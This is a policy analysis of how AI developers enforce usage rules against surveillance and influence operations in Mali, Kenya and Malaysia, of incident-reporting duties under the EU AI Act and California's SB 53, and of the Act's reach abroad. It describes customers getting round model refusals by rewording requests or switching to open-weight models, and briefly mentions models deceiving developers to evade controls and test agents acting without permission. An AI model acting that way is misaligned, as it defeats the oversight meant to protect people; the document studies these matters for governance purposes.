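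Anthropic found the Malaysian platform through its own detection systems. In Kenya it acted on a tip from OpenAI, which had noticed a repeat offender on its own service. The entry on Mali does not explain how Anthropic learned of the consultant. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped off Anthropic about a Russian operation that fed propaganda to a radio station in the Central African Republic. After a lead from Meta, OpenAI similarly began investigating a Russian operation that planted articles on African news sites.

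These tips passed between American technology companies or came from specialist researchers who knew whom to contact. No Kenyan or Malaysian institution appears among the sources. A Kenyan election observer who noticed fifty similar posts could complain to X but could not tell which company's model had written them. A developer could cheaply fix part of this problem by giving electoral commissions and local researchers a reporting channel like the one OpenAI and Meta already have with their peers.

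Anthropic alone then judges whether the customer has broken the rule. The Kenyan case shows how small the difference between permitted and prohibited use can be. Writing fifty posts for a politician is ordinary campaign work, and the same person used an identical method to advertise retail brands. Anthropic says that agencies in Kenya commonly pay local influencers. The customer broke the rule by giving an instruction to disguise one author as many citizens.

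Enforcement was difficult in Mali because a surveillance system consists largely of ordinary software. Claude can recognise a request to profile a dissident, but a request to fix a database or improve a search page reveals little about its purpose. Anthropic admits this weakness in a case involving Iranian security agencies, where Claude refused explicit requests for profiling but helped with many of the tools. The Malaysian seller described its product as a defence against disinformation. Claude refused several of its requests and identified one of the dossiers as political defamation, after which the seller softened the wording and continued. Claude judges each request separately when deciding whether to refuse, so only somebody who looks at the whole account can see what the customer is building.

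The rule on surveillance, read literally, would bar Claude from helping with lawful interception in any country, because a police wiretap is non-consensual even when a judge has approved it. Anthropic did not need to decide in the Mali case whether the rule goes that far, because the consultant had set out to avoid the courts. It would have to decide if a government with independent judges and a proper warrant system asked for the same engineering help.

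### What a ban achieves

Anthropic banned the accounts in all three cases and built ways to detect similar behaviour in future. It acknowledges that the ban in Mali disrupted the consultant's design work but not the deployment of the platform, Lakana 360. Claude helped design the platform but was never needed to operate it, because Lakana 360 runs a local model on the intelligence service's own premises.

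Elsewhere, actors have moved to open-source models once Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement created too much friction, according to Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. A developer can no longer monitor customers who make this move.

The effect of a ban depends on what the customer was using the model for. Many downloadable models can write fifty short posts, so the Kenyan operator probably lost a few hours. Designing a national surveillance platform is harder. The Malian consultant was building a system around local models and still chose Claude for the engineering, which suggests that Claude was better at it, or at least more convenient.

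An earlier ban also causes a longer delay. Suppose the consultant needs ten months to build the platform with Claude and twenty with a weaker open-weight model. If Anthropic bans the account after one month, the remaining nine months of work take eighteen, and the platform is nine months late. If it bans the account after nine months, the platform is one month late. A developer that wants to slow a surveillance project therefore gains much more from spotting it early than from enforcing the ban strictly at the end.

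Some customers come back. A person in Bangladesh who produced fake news to support an opposition party rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects the people behind the operation to try again. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier. The operation returned with content aimed at Africa and the United Kingdom, and used other companies' AI tools to make videos.

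OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains the clearest example of an operation that continued after a model refused to help. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. Other documents from the account described teams experimenting with open-weight Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own machines, though OpenAI could not confirm this.

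The campaign still did badly. OpenAI found posts that matched the plan on several platforms, but hardly anyone had seen them. The most popular version of one video had four views. According to the user, the platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. The social media companies therefore did more damage to the campaign than the refusal did, because the operators could switch to another model more easily than they could find another audience.

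The February report also shows that a developer loses information when it bans an account. OpenAI would not have learned that the campaign had gone ahead if the user had been unable to log in after the refusal. A ban in mid-October would have denied the user some help with editing, and OpenAI would have known much less about the operation. A company can reasonably leave an account open for a few weeks to find out who is behind it if the help it gives in the meantime is trivial. In Mali, waiting would have been a mistake, because each extra week of engineering improved the platform.

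The two companies otherwise work in much the same way. Each bans the accounts, shares information with other companies and publishes a description of the operation that others can use. Both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content that stays within a single community, to six. The Kenyan posts were in category one and the Malaysian platform was in category two. OpenAI put the Russian operation at the low end of category four because news sites in Africa had published its planted articles.

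A ban is still worth imposing because it takes the best tools away from people who evidently wanted them, and the company learns from the investigation what to look for next time. But publishing the findings may help the country concerned more than the ban does. Malians now have a detailed public description of a system that can assemble a dossier on any of them, and journalists and lawyers there can take precautions they had no reason to take before.

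### Whom to tell when the authority may be involved

In its account of the surveillance cases, Anthropic says it shared information with industry partners and authorities "as appropriate" where an operation had effects beyond its own platform. Anthropic does not name a local authority it informed in any of the three entries. It did inform government authorities about an Iranian customer who was compiling material for targeting US naval forces and had also been doing software work for Iranian state systems, including a surveillance platform.

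Deciding whether to tell the affected government is easy when the state is the victim. The same report describes a Russian espionage group that broke into a North African government's technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records. That government would want to know and is in the best position to help. In Mali, however, a rule of always telling the affected government would have meant warning the people who ordered the platform.

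In the Mali case, the other possible recipients each have drawbacks. The courts are the natural choice, since the platform was built to avoid them, but a judge would need considerable courage to act against the intelligence service. The three mobile operators could check how the state is reaching their customers' data, but the state licenses them and can arrest their local staff. Anthropic could tell its own government, which might bring diplomatic pressure but would also make the company look like a source for American intelligence, including to legitimate customers in other countries.

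Human rights organisations and regional or United Nations bodies are better placed to help. They cannot switch off the platform, but they can preserve evidence, advise people at risk and raise the matter without depending on the Malian government. Anthropic could tell them more than it publishes, such as how the system selects people for closer attention, if they agree to protect sources and not to spread the technical details. Anthropic still needs to publish, because a developer has no other way to reach the owners of 25 million SIM cards.

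Malaysia was harder to judge because the regulator was the seller's hoped-for customer, neither plainly a victim nor an offender. The day after publication, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission said that the matters described were not part of its functions or mandate and that it had taken no part in them. It also said, as Haizan (2026) reported in *Laporan Anthropic*, that it was studying Anthropic's findings. The following day, *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that political parties were calling for a joint investigation and stronger laws.

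The regulator then needed information that only Anthropic had. It was still seeking clarification on 4 November, almost eight weeks after publication, according to The Star's *MCMC quizzing Anthropic on voter manipulation claim, says Fahmi* (2026). Vila Camino's *Malasia pide explicaciones a Anthropic por el presunto uso de su IA* (2026) reports that on 17 November the communications ministry told an opposition MP in writing that the regulator was asking the company who was behind the operation. Six days later the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, told parliament that there had been no progress because Anthropic had not replied. Another opposition MP complained that the answer was the same as on 11 November, according to Morden's *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (2026). The Star's *Report AI political manipulation, Teo tells MPs*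 (2026) reports that Teo advised MPs with their own evidence to give it to parliament or the regulator.

This is the government's version, and Anthropic may have reasons for caution. Handing a customer's records to a foreign regulator without a court order could endanger innocent people, and the seller had tried to sell to this regulator. But a company that publishes an accusation about a country's elections should be ready for that country's questions. It could at least reply with a date, explain what legal process it needs and share the findings that contain no personal data. Malaysia has a working parliament, several parties and a lively press, but after ten weeks its regulator had nothing new to investigate, and a poorer state would probably do worse.

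A developer could reduce the risk of notifying only the wrong institution by sending the same notice to two that do not answer to the same minister. In Malaysia these could have been the regulator and a parliamentary committee with opposition members, since the opposition was already asking questions. In Kenya the electoral commission would be a sensible first choice, because the posts favoured the government, although Anthropic found no government involvement. Kenya's government also has a declaration with Anthropic, which might provide a contact for less sensitive cases. A developer should not notify any body that its own evidence connects to the operation, and it should be willing to send these notices whether or not a law requires them.

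### Enforcement without a local mandate

Nobody in Mali, Kenya or Malaysia chose Anthropic to regulate political speech or the security services. The San Francisco company wrote the rule, investigated, decided whether it had been broken and enforced that decision. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made a more general complaint when Anthropic's report came out. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, he said it was uncomfortable for such companies to be making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

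The complaint has more force in some countries than in others. Disguised political marketing is common in Kenya, and a Kenyan could say that restricting it is up to Kenya's parliament. Mali's government is fighting an armed insurgency and would presumably argue that it alone can decide how to look for attackers. A Malian official could also fairly ask whether Anthropic would investigate an American agency as hard. The nine influence operations in Anthropic's report came from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe, and none from the United States. The surveillance cases involved China, Iran, West Africa and commercial vendors. This may instead reflect who misuses Claude most, or what Anthropic thought notable.

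Defenders of enforcement can reply that a ban is only a refusal to do business, since Mali's intelligence service lost a supplier but kept its platform, data and powers. This reply is strongest when bans achieve least. A developer isn't governing a customer who can immediately switch to a competitor. But if all the capable developers enforced the same rule and shared tips, as OpenAI and Anthropic did over Kenya, they would together decide what a small state could build. Open-weight models currently prevent that, so the objection to enforcement is weaker today than it would be if enforcement worked better.

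A second reply is that Anthropic had no neutral option. If it had known about Lakana 360 and kept serving the consultant, it would have been helping a security service watch the whole population without a court's permission, which no Malian voter had approved either. The company's decision also happened to agree with Malian law, which requires a court order for some of the records. When the two agree, a developer can answer the charge of imposing foreign values by pointing to the country's own rules.

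These replies justify the bans better than they justify the way Anthropic reached its findings. The Istanbul company has been publicly accused of manipulating an election and denies any involvement. No court has heard the evidence, and the regulator that might test the accusation cannot get an answer. Anthropic could answer much of the objection by telling customers why it has banned them, letting an outside reviewer hear appeals, and showing that reviewer the evidence before naming a private firm. Some suspects would use the notice to hide their traces, so in serious cases Anthropic would have to secure the evidence before explaining the ban.

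Local law could eventually provide the missing mandate. Malaysia's digital ministry is drafting a law on AI governance, and if parliament uses it to set rules on election manipulation, developers could enforce those rules in Malaysia in addition to their own. In Mali, a policy of following local law would have supported the ban only while the government kept the court-order requirement.

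## Incident reporting when the affected country has no authority to notify

Anthropic decided whom to tell about the operations in Mali, Kenya and Malaysia. Companies have less freedom when an AI system kills or injures somebody, because the European Union and California require them to report some of these cases. But legislators wrote these laws to inform their own authorities, and the country where the harm happens may not be notified.

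### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires two kinds of company to report incidents. Article 73 covers companies that sell "high-risk" systems, such as those used in credit scoring, recruitment or medical devices. Article 55 covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. These developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety and security chapter sets exact reporting deadlines.

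Both articles use the same definition of a serious incident, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of Union law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough to meet this definition, whereas OpenAI's safety framework counts deaths as severe harm only when there are thousands of them.

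California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report "critical safety incidents", and the statute lists four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
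- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

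| | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Does harm elsewhere count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems on the EU market | Authority of the member state where the incident occurred; for some providers, the EU's AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No |
| Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Unclear |
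| EU code of practice | Developers that have signed it | As for Article 55 | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Unclear |
| SB 53 | Developers of models above the training threshold | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if people are in imminent danger | Yes |

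The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the reporting deadline runs from the day the developer learns its model was involved in an incident. The developer must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports must cover the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the root cause, which is most of what a health ministry would want to know.

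Article 73 of the EU AI Act excludes harm outside the EU because, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, reports go to the authorities of the member states "where that incident occurred". A death in Malawi would therefore not be covered. The two-day reporting deadline for widespread infringements also applies only when people in several member states are harmed, so a fault that hurt patients in twenty African countries would not trigger it.

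Article 55 is less clear about deaths outside the EU. The definition of a serious incident doesn't limit where a death must occur. But Article 55 also requires developers to assess risks "at Union level", and the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the Union market, so a developer could argue that it has no duty to report deaths elsewhere. Because the AI Office could reply that a model with a dangerous fault in one country probably has the same fault in Europe, a cautious developer would report them.

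California's SB 53 has no territorial limit, and its 24-hour rule does not require the "appropriate" authority to be American. A developer could therefore satisfy the rule by warning a foreign government, but the rule covers only the incidents listed in the law.

Some of the European duties have little practical effect yet. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for products such as medical devices, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains.

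### Deaths that nobody has to report to the ministry

In the earlier example of an imagined health ministry, 140 clinics in a low-income country use the same AI assistant. A local firm built the assistant on an American company's frontier model, accessed through an API. In the main local language, the assistant sometimes confuses the total daily dose with the dose to give each time, so a child who needs a medicine three times a day can receive three times the correct amount.

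Suppose each clinic treats 20 children a month for severe infections, and one in twenty dies even with the right treatment. The mistake affects one child in ten and doubles that child's risk of dying. An average clinic would have one death a month without the mistake, and the mistake adds one every ten months, too few for a nurse to notice. Across the country, the assistant causes 14 extra deaths a month, or 42 in three months.

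Suppose a nurse checks a dose suggested by an AI assistant against a printed chart, finds an error and tells the local firm that supplies the assistant. EU law does not cover a firm that sells only in its own country, and SB 53 covers only companies that train frontier models. If the country has no reporting law of its own, the firm can correct the assistant without telling the ministry about the error. This is the easiest gap to close, because the ministry can require suppliers by contract to report dangerous errors.

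The firm may also complain to the American developer. The developer does not have to report the incident to California, because nobody stole the model's weights, and the model did not deceive anyone, escape control, or play a part in a weapon or a crime. Even if the same fault killed 420 children in ten countries, far more than the threshold of 50 deaths, a wrong dose would still not be on the list of reportable incidents.

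The EU code is more demanding. If it covers deaths outside the Union, the developer has ten days to report them to the AI Office. But neither Article 55 nor the code obliges the developer or the AI Office to inform the country concerned, so the AI Office could know about the deaths without the ministry responsible for the clinics being told.

Suppose instead that the firm also sells its assistant in Portugal. Article 73 still does not help, because the children died outside the EU. When the place of an incident is unknown, the Commission's draft guidance uses the deployer's business location, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, but the deployers here are the clinics, which are also outside the EU. The assistant would probably count as a medical device, and for devices Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because separate EU rules already require manufacturers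 to report deaths.

Those device rules take account of events abroad in order to protect people in Europe. A manufacturer that corrects a device in another country must tell European authorities if the fault also affects devices sold in the EU. What happened in the clinics would therefore make Portuguese patients safer, but the ministry in the clinics' own country would still have no right to a report.

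### Reporting duties in other countries

A ministry writing its own reporting law would find few to copy. Schwab and colleagues divide a reporting duty into four parts: a body that receives the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. Across twenty jurisdictions, they found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents and recorded 78 absences. Only three provisions include both a deadline and a consequence. Two are European, and the third requires Brazilian courts to report harm from generative AI within 72 hours.

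Among the jurisdictions the study covered, only the EU has a binding rule in force that requires AI providers to report incidents. The study did not cover the United States, so these counts leave out California's SB 53. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have no provision on reporting. Kenya's 2025 strategy promises a reporting channel, but the government has not set it up.

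Some governments reuse existing reporting channels for cyberattacks, fraud or breaches of personal data. These channels keep their original reporting criteria, which would not cover a wrong drug dose suggested by an AI model. Israel's authority on money laundering avoided this problem by telling firms to file a report when they suspect fraud that uses generative AI. A health ministry could similarly adapt its forms for suspected side effects by asking whether software suggested the dose.

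Gomez and colleagues (2026), whose comparison Schwab and colleagues summarise, found that neither the EU nor the Californian regime has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report. In the imagined country, 280 children receive a triple dose each month, and 252 of them survive. Many of the survivors would be ill for a day or two, which is not serious harm, so none of these cases would have to be reported even in Europe, although together they would be strong evidence of a fault.

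Neither regime also requires companies to report near misses. When the nurse catches a triple dose before giving it, she has found the fault without anybody being hurt, but no law requires the company to report it. The EU code defines near misses, but a developer must report one only if it has reasonable grounds to think that the safety case for its model has been materially undermined. Gomez and colleagues object that the developer both sees the problem and decides whether it matters. South Korea's voluntary guidelines for financial companies are stricter, because the possibility of a systemic incident is enough to trigger a report.

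Companies sometimes disclose near misses anyway. In July 2026 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents acting without permission against real systems during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Developers could likewise publish dosing errors that users catch, at least in languages where they know the model is weak.

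### What incident databases miss

Without official reports, governments can turn to public collections of AI incidents. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on press coverage. Its annual count rose 55 per cent, from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, and an OECD monitor shows a similar trend. Some of the increase may come from greater press interest in AI, and wider use of AI would produce more incidents even if each system were no less safe than before.

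A worldwide total does not show how many of these incidents happened in poor countries, but the database probably undercounts them. For the clinic deaths to enter the database, somebody would have to connect them with the assistant and persuade a journalist to write about the link, and an editor would have to find the article, which might be in a language that few editors read. Each step is less likely for deaths in a rural district than for deaths in London, so a country may have no entries because nobody there was looking for incidents.

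Research on deployed systems is just as sparse. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and found no fully published audit from sub-Saharan Africa. Yet researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the public sector of Latin America alone. Eticas, the organisation behind the audit count, carries out audits and wants funders to pay for more of them, but audits would still be scarce if the count had missed a few. The AI safety institutes do not fill the gap, because they have no mandate to monitor systems already in use.

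### Getting a report to the country concerned

The simplest remedy is for a company that reports a death to the AI Office to send the same report to the country where the person died. The European Commission has already drafted a template for Article 73 reports, published with *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), so the extra work would be small. A country with no AI regulator could nominate its health ministry or national cybersecurity team as the contact. The AI Office could also forward reports itself, much as national authorities in the EU must already forward theirs to the Commission.

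Copying a report helps only if there is one to copy, which in the clinic case depends on a disputed reading of Article 55. Developers could resolve this by promising to notify governments, within the code's ten days, of any death anywhere in which their model was probably involved. The promise would also have to cover firms that build on their models, since a developer that sells access through an API often doesn't know its model is being used in a clinic.

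A shared international register would address a different weakness, the failure to combine reports of separate incidents. Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for comparing incidents across companies and models in any of the jurisdictions they studied. National medicine agencies already pool reports of suspected side effects, and the calculation in the clinic example shows why pooling is useful.

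The country expects about 140 deaths a month among the children treated, and chance alone moves that number up or down by about 12, so the 14 extra deaths in one month are easy to mistake for chance. After three months there are 42 extra deaths against a normal variation of about 20, which should cause concern. If ten similar countries used assistants with the same fault and pooled their figures, they would see 140 extra deaths in the first month against a normal variation of about 37, which is hard to explain by chance.

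| | Expected deaths | Normal variation | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinic, three months | 3 | about 2 | 0.3 |
| One country, one month | 140 | about 12 | 14 |
| One country, three months | 420 | about 20 | 42 |
| Ten countries, one month | 1,400 | about 37 | 140 |

The calculation assumes that the countries know their normal death rate and that it is steady, but a bad malaria season could hide the signal or be mistaken for it. A register that also recorded which model and language each clinic used would work better, because it could compare clinics that use the assistant with clinics that don't. Someone must also run the register. The OECD has a common reporting framework, which the Commission wants its own guidance to match, but few poor countries belong to the OECD. A United Nations body would have a better claim to represent them but would probably take longer to set up.

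Both ideas depend on somebody noticing the harm, and clinicians are the most likely to notice it. The EU code requires developers to give users and third parties a way to report incidents, and SB 53 provides for a public reporting channel. A nurse in the imagined country could use either if she knew which company's model was behind the assistant and could write in a language the company's staff read. A button in the assistant that sent her report to the firm, the developer and the ministry at once would be far more useful.

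Funders could require such a button. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that development banks and foundations are best placed to demand scrutiny where no regulator does, because they pay for much of the important AI in poorer countries. The Inter-American Development Bank, for example, commissioned an independent audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate and that had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits by 2021. A grant for a clinic assistant could pay for an audit and also require the builder to report errors. Such conditions would not cover free apps or anything a ministry buys with its own money.

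### The alerts promised in Paris

The newest promise to share incident reports is in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026. The declaration's signatories committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. Its text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), mentions "serious cyber and AI control incidents and other material precursor signals of serious harm". "Precursor signals" could include near misses, which neither the EU nor California requires companies to report.

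The clinic deaths fit less well, because they are not a cyber incident and nobody lost control of the model. A government could argue that a dosing error in one language is a precursor signal of serious harm, but a company could as easily disagree. The signatories also promised little. They recognised the value of improving existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but set no deadline. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

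The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), included six governments, none of them African. The later Dutch list adds Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. The companies that signed include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The declaration's promise would therefore not cover an assistant built on Gemini or on a Chinese open-weight model.

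Sierra Leone is the only African signatory and by far the poorest country on the list. Its president, Julius Maada Bio, has called for a greater African voice in governing frontier AI (Office of the President of Sierra Leone, *Sierra Leone's President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation*). The government could start by asking each company that signed to name a contact and to send the government any report about harm in Sierra Leone. The companies could agree to this without waiting for a new mechanism, and a refusal would be useful for the government to know about.

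### Confidentiality and governments that would misuse reports

Companies will object that incident reports contain patients' records, trade secrets and details of weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Article 78 of the AI Act addresses this concern by letting the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. A small health ministry is unlikely to have such an arrangement.

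A developer can warn the ministry without disclosing confidential information. A useful warning would name the assistant, the medicine and the language, describe the error, and tell clinics to check doses against the printed chart. This fits in a paragraph and does not reveal how the model works. Cyber incidents are harder to report safely, because a description of the weakness may be enough for someone to exploit it. Developers could send a short notice at once and hold back the technical details until they have fixed the fault, as software companies commonly do.

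Fear of lawsuits is a harder obstacle to remove. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this will hold in practice. India's government guidelines propose a national database where AI incidents can be reported without threat of a penalty. This design suits cross-border notices particularly well, because a country that cannot fine a foreign developer gives up no enforcement power by promising not to.

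Some governments would misuse incident reports, so a rule on copying reports to the affected government needs an exception for cases like Mali's, where the evidence implicates the government. The government should normally be told when an accident harms patients.

Even a report about doses can hurt someone if it identifies the clinic, because an embarrassed minister could punish the nurse who complained. The copy that goes to the government should therefore leave out the source and, where possible, the place. The ministry might also suppress the report. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an audit of a child-welfare system in Latin America that scored 3.9 million children and in practice detected poverty. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, and nobody has released it. Keeping a copy in an international register would make such reports harder to suppress.

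A government could also use an incident as an excuse to block a chatbot that its citizens rely on for news. Withholding the report would do little to prevent this, because the government could find another excuse, and it would leave patients without a warning. Where no ministry exists to receive a report, or none can be trusted with one, the firm can still display the warning in the assistant at every clinic that uses it.

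## The EU AI Act as a standard for countries outside the EU

The European Union's AI Act can affect other countries in two ways. Companies may follow it everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper to run than two, or governments may copy its rules, such as a duty to report incidents, into their own law instead of drafting them from nothing. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this spread of EU rules the Brussels effect. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) follows Bradford in calling adoption by companies the de facto effect and copying by governments the de jure effect.

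If companies apply the EU AI Act everywhere, Malawi benefits without hiring any officials, but it has no legal right to object when a company stops doing so. Copying the Act into its own law would give Malawi that right, which is useful only if it has officials to investigate and courts to hear the case.

### Whom the Act binds, and from when

Under Article 2, the Act applies to a company that sells an AI system or model in the EU, wherever the company has its offices. It also applies to a company abroad if people in the EU use what its system produces. An American developer that offers a model in Paris must comply, and so must a firm in Nairobi that ranks job applicants for a German employer. The Act does not protect applicants whom the same firm ranks for a Kenyan bank with the same software. The most serious breaches carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover,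 according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times.

Every developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The 2024 text presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

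Free and open-source models are exempt from the transparency rules unless they pose a systemic risk, as the Berlin think tank interface explains. Many African developers build on small open-weight models. An open model that fits on a phone is very unlikely to reach the systemic-risk threshold, so the Act requires little of its maker beyond a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

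The Act's duties start on different dates, and the EU changed several of them in July 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models released from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls; machine-readable marks on the output of new systems that generate text, images, audio or video |
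| 2 December 2026 | The same marks for generative systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives the dates for general-purpose models, Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) those for marking, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* the new ones for high-risk systems. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. That was six days before the first high-risk rules were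 due to apply. One reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have the technical standards and guidelines that would turn the legal requirements into working procedures, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

The Omnibus did not postpone the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, so frontier developers already face enforcement. Most companies that sell AI for hiring, credit or medical care, however, have at least another year to prepare.

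### Whether companies can comply in Europe alone

Companies will apply the Act's rules outside the EU only if complying in the EU alone is impossible or too expensive. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* lists this among the conditions for a Brussels effect. If a company can easily divide its product by market, it can sell a compliant version in the EU and a less restricted one elsewhere.

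Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, describes a compliance team at a frontier developer preparing its first safety report under the EU's code of practice. The team can write the report for Europe alone or make it useful to regulators in other countries too. Schwab and colleagues explain why Christoph does not expect the AI Act to spread to other countries as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did. To comply with the GDPR, companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, and then had no reason to keep weaker systems for other countries. Under the AI Act, the trained model can stay the same in every market, and only the risk assessments and disclosures change. Maintaining two levels of paperwork costs little because the main expense is the model, which the company has already paid for.

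Iradukunda argues the opposite in a 2025 work that Schwab and colleagues also summarise. The safety measures in the code apply to the model, and customising a model for each market is costly, so developers that sign the code will treat it as their baseline worldwide. Even countries unaware of the code would then get safer models without doing anything.

The two positions are closer than they look. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself, but only if it specifies them early enough. A safeguard that concerns the model does not necessarily protect people outside the EU, though. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights, which are the same for every user, but classifiers and account monitoring run alongside the model on the developer's servers, and the developer can switch them off for particular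 countries.

Whether a developer would extend the safety measures it takes for the EU to users elsewhere probably depends on whether it pays for a measure once or every time somebody uses the model. Suppose refusal training costs $20 million. Once the developer has paid for it, a second model without the training would save nothing and would need its own testing, so everybody would get the safer model. Now suppose monitoring adds 5 per cent to computing costs and the developer spends $1 billion a year on computing for users outside the EU. Switching off monitoring for them would save $50 million a year, far more than it would cost to maintain two settings.

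But a developer that did this would have trouble satisfying the AI Office, because cyberattacks and biological weapons cross borders. For this kind of misuse, Iradukunda's conclusion is more convincing.

The Act's effect outside the EU is much weaker for harm that stays in one country. If a model recommends a triple dose in a Malawian clinic or helps someone defraud Kenyans in Kiswahili, the AI Office has little reason to act, and the developer has to pay for extra tests in each language. The marks on generated images and video are an intermediate case. They cost very little per image, so developers will probably leave them on everywhere. An electoral commission in Lilongwe could then check a suspicious video for a mark, but a missing mark would prove nothing, because the video might come from a tool whose maker ignores the Act.

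There is little evidence yet of what companies do. In a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, cited in the Brussels Times article, nearly half of those that mention the Act in their disclosures have headquarters outside the EU. But a company may mention the Act only because it poses a legal risk to its European business. The same article describes American firms that responded to earlier EU rules by redesigning only their European services. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI, the maker of Grok, rejected most of it. Both must still obey the Act, but they can argue for other ways of doing so.

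### The draft laws of Kenya and Ethiopia

Governments that copy the Act tend to adopt its risk tiers, which ban the most dangerous uses and set conditions for high-risk ones. The Inter-Parliamentary Union finds that the Act has influenced legislation in Morocco, Peru and Türkiye. Tech Hive Advisory's *Review of Angola's Proposed Law on Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar approach in Angola's draft law, and Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026) describes one in a Thai draft of July 2026.

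Kenya's AI bill, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu, had its first reading in April 2026 and was still on parliament's active list in August. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest, The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) describes four risk tiers with names much like the EU's. Anyone who provides or deploys a high-risk system would have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights beforehand, keep documentation and make its decisions explainable. A new AI Commissioner would classify systems, audit them, keep a public register of the high-risk ones and investigate complaints.

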